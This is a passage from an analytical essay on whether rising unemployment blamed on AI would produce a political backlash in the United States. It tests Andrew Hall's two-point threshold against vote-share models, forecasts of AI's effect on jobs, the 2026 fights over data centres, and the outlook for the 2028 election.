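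Democrats would not necessarily benefit. They already represent most of the exposed places, so angry voters there could punish them as the local incumbents. The studies of imports and robots found that lost jobs often moved people to the right, but most of those people were factory workers in conservative places. There is no good precedent for a shock that mainly hits graduates in big cities.

### Rising hostility and falling unemployment

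People can turn against a technology and demand limits on it without a rise in unemployment, as they have with AI. Bove reports that a growing share of Americans felt more negative than positive about AI in 2026, and that opinion of AI in the NBC poll had fallen sharply. Unemployment fell slightly over the same period.

It would be a mistake to conclude that unemployment has no effect on hostility. Suppose that

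$$\Delta H = b\,\Delta U + \Delta X$$

where $\Delta H$ is the change in the share of people hostile to AI, $\Delta U$ is the change in the unemployment rate, $b$ is the effect of one point of unemployment, and $\Delta X$ is the effect of everything else, such as electricity bills and news coverage. For illustration, let hostility rise by 10 points while unemployment falls by half a point.

| If one point of unemployment adds | The fall in unemployment changes hostility by | Everything else must have added |
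|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 10 points |
| 5 points | −2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 10 points | −5 points | 15 points |

All three rows fit the same year equally well. Unemployment barely moved, so even a large effect would be easy to miss among the other changes. Data from one country in one year cannot settle how people would react if unemployment rose.

Job fears could still be a large part of $\Delta X$. An office worker who sees her firm stop hiring, or her daughter apply for fifty jobs without an interview, has reasons to worry that don't show up in the national unemployment rate. Some of the people investing in AI take the danger seriously. RAISE US began with more than $500 million, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the chief executive of RAISE US, former commerce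 secretary Gina Raimondo, warned of "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country". Her warning is not a research finding, and it concerns unemployment that has not happened yet.

Hostility to AI can also reduce the job losses that people fear. Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, writing for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, describe a possible future in which regulation and public scepticism slow the spread of AI enough to keep its effects on work manageable. In that case, a backlash before mass layoffs would make them less likely, and researchers who later found few AI job losses might wrongly conclude that the fears had been unfounded.

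How hostility to AI affects elections depends on whether voters can express it on the ballot. People who dislike AI but trust neither party to deal with it have no obvious choice in a race between a Democrat and a Republican. A ballot measure lets them vote on a data centre without choosing a party, which may be why the clearest restrictions so far have come from local votes.

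## Would a two-point rise in unemployment blamed on AI cause a backlash?

Americans voted to restrict data centres in 2026 while unemployment was falling. Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy at Stanford, nevertheless expects the real backlash against AI to start only if unemployment rises by two points and the public blames AI. The governing party would probably lose votes after a rise of that size, and in a close race it could lose the presidency. But the evidence does not show that a backlash would start at two points, and Hall calls the figure arbitrary.

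### Where the two points come from

Hall runs Free Systems, a research lab on AI and politics that he launched in late 2025, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. He made the prediction in a May 2026 essay, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. He uses "backlash" to mean concrete demands for punitive policies, and he gave three reasons for thinking the United States did not have one yet.

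Few voters cared much about AI. When a Fox News poll in April let people name any issue as the country's most important, no more than 1% named AI. Politicians had not taken up radical measures either. Hall used AI coding agents to collect state bills on AI from the previous three years, and found that most of those about work would limit how employers monitor staff or use software to hire and fire them. Democrats and Republicans also disagreed when pollsters asked about specific regulations rather than regulation in general.

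Hall then used recent estimates, which suggest that the governing party loses about one point of vote share when unemployment rises by one point. A two-point rise before the 2028 election could therefore lose the Republicans two points, and a loss that size would have defeated Donald Trump in 2024. Hall concluded that a two-point rise is big enough to matter. He thinks a rise of five or six points would wipe the Republicans out in 2028, and that 10% to 20% unemployment could realign the parties as the New Deal did.

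This reasoning gives a different threshold for every election, because the threshold is just the rise that would overturn the winner's lead:

$$\text{rise needed} = \frac{\text{loss of vote share that erases the lead}}{\text{share lost per point of unemployment}}$$

| Share lost per point of unemployment | To erase the 2012 lead | To erase the 2020 lead | To erase the 2024 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
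| 0.5 points | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 point (Hall's figure) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2.3 points (Fair's 1978 estimate) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

At Hall's rate, a rise of less than one point would have been enough in 2024. One point of vote share per point of unemployment is at the high end of the defensible range for a rise without a recession.

### Is losing votes a backlash?

A government that loses two points of the vote has not suffered a backlash by Hall's definition. One voter in fifty has changed sides, and the opposition may have won those voters over by promising cheaper groceries. Hall's estimate shows when unemployment could decide an election, but not whether the winners would then punish AI companies.

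Hall's earlier research with James Feigenbaum gives some support for a link, finding that members of Congress became more protectionist where areas had lost jobs to Chinese imports. But those losses were local, so this evidence does not suggest a national threshold of two points.

Hall expects severe demands, such as bans on using AI in particular sectors, a rule that workers must consent before their employer automates, far heavier taxes, and intervention against the largest AI companies. The companies have proposed much milder measures. OpenAI, for example, has suggested a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Hall doubts that voters would accept a settlement that the firms responsible for the disruption wrote before the people it hurt had organised.

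Voters might instead demand more help from the state. In a survey in the winter of 2025–26, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, and 48% supported a universal basic income, compared with 37% of economists. A two-point rise in unemployment could therefore strengthen demands for expensive new programmes without producing a backlash in Hall's sense.

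### When the economy grows and jobs disappear

Hall also warns that the vote estimates may not apply to AI, because they come mostly from periods when output and jobs fell together. In the "jobless prosperity" he describes, AI makes the economy grow while it puts people out of work.

In a simple model, a government loses $a$ points of the vote for each point that unemployment rises and $g$ points for each point that economic growth falls. As a rule of thumb, growth falls by about two points for each point that unemployment rises in a recession, so researchers observe a total loss of about $a + 2g$ for each point of unemployment. Many combinations of $a$ and $g$ add up to the same one-point loss.

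Now suppose that unemployment rises by two points while growth runs one point above normal. (For comparison, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of 2.5% a year by 2050 in general, and 3.5% if AI advances very fast.) The government's loss is then $2a - g$:

| Effect of unemployment, $a$ | Effect of growth, $g$ | Loss in a recession, per point of unemployment | Loss after a two-point rise in a boom |
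|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows fit past recessions equally well. Gordon's findings on American presidential elections are closest to the bottom row, because growth helped predict the outcome and unemployment had no clear effect of its own. Kayser and Peress found that unemployment affects votes directly and not through the news, which gives some reason to prefer the higher rows.

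The model leaves out anger at being excluded from a boom, which Hall thinks would matter most. In the fast-AI scenario, the economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 75% of the country's wealth by 2030, up from 71% in 2023. Nobody has measured how voters would react to unemployment and rising fortunes together on a large scale. Hall's nearest comparison is the Industrial Revolution, when Britain had Chartism, a mass movement for the vote, and political adjustment took most of a century. He also points out that the financial elite's heavy losses in the Great Depression made the New Deal easier to pass. In an AI boom, by contrast, the people with the most to lose from redistribution would be richer than ever.

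A growing economy would also make it easier to help people who lose their jobs, because tax revenue would probably hold up better than in a recession. Radical parties seem to gain less from unemployment in countries with generous welfare states.

### Whom would voters blame?

Hall's second condition is that the public clearly believes AI is responsible. This may be harder to meet than the first, because people who lost work to machines have often blamed imports or immigrants. Experts also disagree about the current job market. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in mid-2026 that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed much of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. Hall notes that recent graduates' unemployment rate rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

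AI may still attract blame more easily than robots did. Employers openly cite it when they announce layoffs, and its developers have predicted that it will destroy jobs. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that a significant part of the public already sees AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers. The researchers argue that whether parties can exploit the issue depends on whom people believe AI helps and hurts.

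If voters do blame AI companies, they may blame the president less. Spanish voters may have punished governments for offshoring because they thought the government could have prevented it. Hall's estimate of lost votes assumes that people blame the government, while his backlash requires them to blame AI. Both can happen if the opposition persuades voters that the government let the companies do it. Democrats tried something similar in 2026, when their congressional campaign committee attacked Republicans for backing tax breaks for data centre developers, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

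Companies also hold much of the evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Hall wants them to publish data on how people use their models, so that the public can tell how much unemployment AI has caused. Kyle Saunders, who writes a newsletter on the politics of AI, agrees this would help but doubts the companies are reliable sources. His *AIPolitics 15* cites reporting that OpenAI held back internal research, including long-run economic forecasts, while Anthropic published detailed figures on how its models are used.

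### How likely is a two-point rise?

Forecasts of AI's effect on unemployment range from half a point to sixteen points. The table measures each forecast from the November 2026 rate of 4.0%.

| Forecast | Unemployment rate | Rise | Extra people out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, while workers adjust | About half a point higher | 0.5 points | 0.9 million |
| Economists' median for 2030 | 5% | 1 point | 1.7 million |
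| Economists' median for 2030 if AI advances very fast | 6% | 2 points | 3.4 million |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–20% | 6–16 points | 10–27 million |

Amodei made his forecast in spring 2025 for the next one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* compares it with the Goldman Sachs forecast and notes that American unemployment has stayed above 10% for a long period only during the Great Depression.

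The two middle rows come from 69 economists who took part in the survey by Karger and colleagues. In the fast scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average, so most of them did not expect Hall's trigger to be reached by then. That 14% is probably too low now. The survey closed in February 2026, and the evaluation group METR has since estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled within a year, as reported by Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

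Faster AI progress would not necessarily persuade the economists that Amodei is right. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Many economists expected businesses to take years to adopt it, as they did with electricity and personal computers.

The unemployment rate also doesn't capture much of the disruption these economists expect. They think 59.3% of adults will be in the labour force in 2030 if AI advances very fast, compared with 61.5% if it advances slowly. With about 270 million adults, that is a difference of nearly 6 million people, far more than the 3.4 million that a two-point rise in unemployment represents. If all of them wanted work and were officially counted as unemployed, the rate would be over 9% instead of 6%.

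This is a practical problem for Hall's suggestion that AI companies commit now to share profits and compensate workers if unemployment reaches a set level. A commitment tied to the official rate might never take effect, even if millions of people had given up looking for work.

### Could a modest rise simply pass?

In *AI and Jobs*, James Pethokoukis (2026) of AEI forecasts that AI's disruption of work will stay within the kind of constant job turnover that Americans already know. There is a good case for this forecast. Goldman's half-point rise in unemployment is less than half the size of the American rise of 2023–25, which reversed without a recession or sustained unrest. Far-right parties have also gained very little after ordinary recessions.

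Displaced workers may also find other jobs. The economist Alex Imas argues that as AI makes more goods and services cheap, people will spend the savings on things they value because a person provides them, such as care, mentoring and in-person service. Saunders considers this a serious challenge to Hall and notes that Imas relies on research in which rising incomes explained more than three-quarters of past shifts between sectors. If workers move into these jobs, the political demand for a grand settlement may never appear.

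However, people who lose their jobs do not always get the new ones created elsewhere in the economy. A laid-off programmer may not want to become a carer, or may have to accept much lower pay. Towns that lost factories to Chinese competition had this problem. Small rises in unemployment have also seldom stayed small in the United States. Even a rise that reverses within two years could lead voters to remove a government if an election falls during it.

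### Does a backlash need any rise at all?

The best case against Hall's threshold is the backlash to AI in the six months after he published it. By July, local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted. Since November's elections and ballot measures, Congress has become much more likely to require testing and approval of the most powerful models, according to Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

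So two of Hall's three reasons for seeing no backlash have weakened, since politicians now propose tough restrictions and the parties are less clearly divided over data centres. His third, that AI is a low priority for voters, still holds. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. Restrictions on AI evidently do not require many voters to rank it first.

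Hall had already considered data centres in May, calling them only one part of AI and citing the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that much of the opposition comes from people who object to any large building project near their homes. But the restrictions are real even if the motives are local, and the protests have spread well beyond a few towns. Saunders thinks that a cultural and political backlash has already arrived but that one over lost jobs has not. That view fits the evidence best, since the 2026 measures restricted buildings and not the use of AI at work. Hall's threshold is therefore a guess only about the backlash that job losses would cause.

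### The risk of violence

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, warns that AI could also lead to political violence. In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), he argues that people harmed by AI often cannot identify anyone who decided to harm them. A worker may lose her job to software even though no manager singled her out. Her anger may turn towards visible targets, such as executives, researchers, data centres or the local officials who approved them.

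He says such grievances are necessary for this violence but far from sufficient. Hundreds of millions of people have such worries, and very few have attacked anyone. He does not predict when violence will occur or how much there will be, so his argument does not support a two-point threshold or any other.

The early attacks do not fit the theory that unemployment drives a backlash against AI. In April 2026, someone attacked the home of an AI company's chief executive, and someone else shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Investigators said the suspect in the first case had written about human extinction. The second attacker left a note about data centres.

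Veilleux-Lepage draws a closer parallel with the Luddites, skilled English textile workers who destroyed machines from 1811 because they had no other way to protect their livelihoods. The history is disputed, but violence against machines seems to have declined as governments introduced regulation and welfare. He argues that people are most likely to turn to violence when they suffer real harm and believe they have no legitimate way to stop it. By that reasoning, ballot measures should reduce the risk of violence, and overriding them would increase it. He also warns that treating critics of AI as extremists could make violence more likely.

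### Will AI dominate the 2028 election?

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he expects voters to react to lost jobs, but also to criminals who use AI for hacking or to make viruses, to government surveillance and to AI in war. If any one of these personally affected enough people, AI could become a bigger political issue without a two-point rise in unemployment.

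He bases his case on how fast AI is improving. Two studies found that the abilities of leading models had doubled about every four months since 2024. Eight more doublings by the election would make them about 250 times as capable. AI was also unpopular before most of this progress, when 26% of voters viewed it positively and 46% negatively.

Public concern about AI may not grow as fast as the technology. In the October poll, more than forty times as many people named the economy first as named AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll about the most important problem facing the country, 3% named AI, a higher share than in the October poll. Some people worried about AI may have answered "the economy" because they fear losing their jobs, so polls like these can understate AI's influence.

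An issue can decide an election without being voters' top concern. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups for AI safety, argues that politicians win by combining small groups of voters who care intensely about particular issues. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to abortion and gun safety, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but can still swing elections. It is easier to believe that AI could have this kind of influence than that it will be the most important issue, as McGuire claims.

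### Who would lose work first?

Many people expect AI to hit young graduates in big cities first. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analysis company Palantir, has said that AI will weaken humanities graduates who mostly vote Democratic and strengthen working-class voters with vocational training. In an NBC poll in March 2026, unfavourable views of AI led favourable ones by 44 points among people aged 18 to 34, while favourable views led by two points among men over 50.

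Hall is less sure. He cites an argument by Imas and Soumitra Shukla that AI may do part of a lawyer's work without replacing the lawyer, because complex jobs combine many tasks, while a simpler job with few tasks may disappear completely. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected industrial and skilled manual jobs to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050 if AI advances very fast. They expected white-collar jobs to stay at about 20%.

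The order matters because a government can lose only votes that it would otherwise have won. Suppose a million voters lose office jobs, and 70% of them already planned to vote against the Republicans. The party could lose at most 300,000 of their votes. If 70% had planned to vote Republican, it could lose 700,000. Young people also vote less when they lose work early. Their parents usually keep their jobs and vote more, so a graduate's failure to find work could affect an election mainly through her family.

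### What a Republican defeat in 2028 could not show

A Republican will be president when Americans vote in 2028. If unemployment has risen by two points and the Republicans lose, voters may have punished the governing party, turned to the Democrats because they trust them more on jobs, or reacted against AI. Each of these would reduce the Republican vote. For a Republican government, the total loss per point of unemployment is

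$$\text{loss} = p + b + c$$

where $p$ is punishment of the government, $b$ is the Democrats' advantage on unemployment and $c$ is the extra effect of anger at AI. An election result gives only the sum.

The Western European estimates show that an AI effect would be hard to identify. In those estimates, $p + b$ was 0.97 points for each one-point rise in unemployment, with no AI involved. A two-point rise would therefore produce a swing of about 1.9 points, close to the two points that Hall predicts, so the Republicans could lose by the margin he expects even if nobody blamed AI.

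Under a Democratic president, $p$ and $b$ would work in opposite directions, so researchers would have a better chance of separating them. The midterms complicate this further, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge what the party has done about AI. Some people angry about lost jobs may then blame a Republican president, and others a Democratic Congress.
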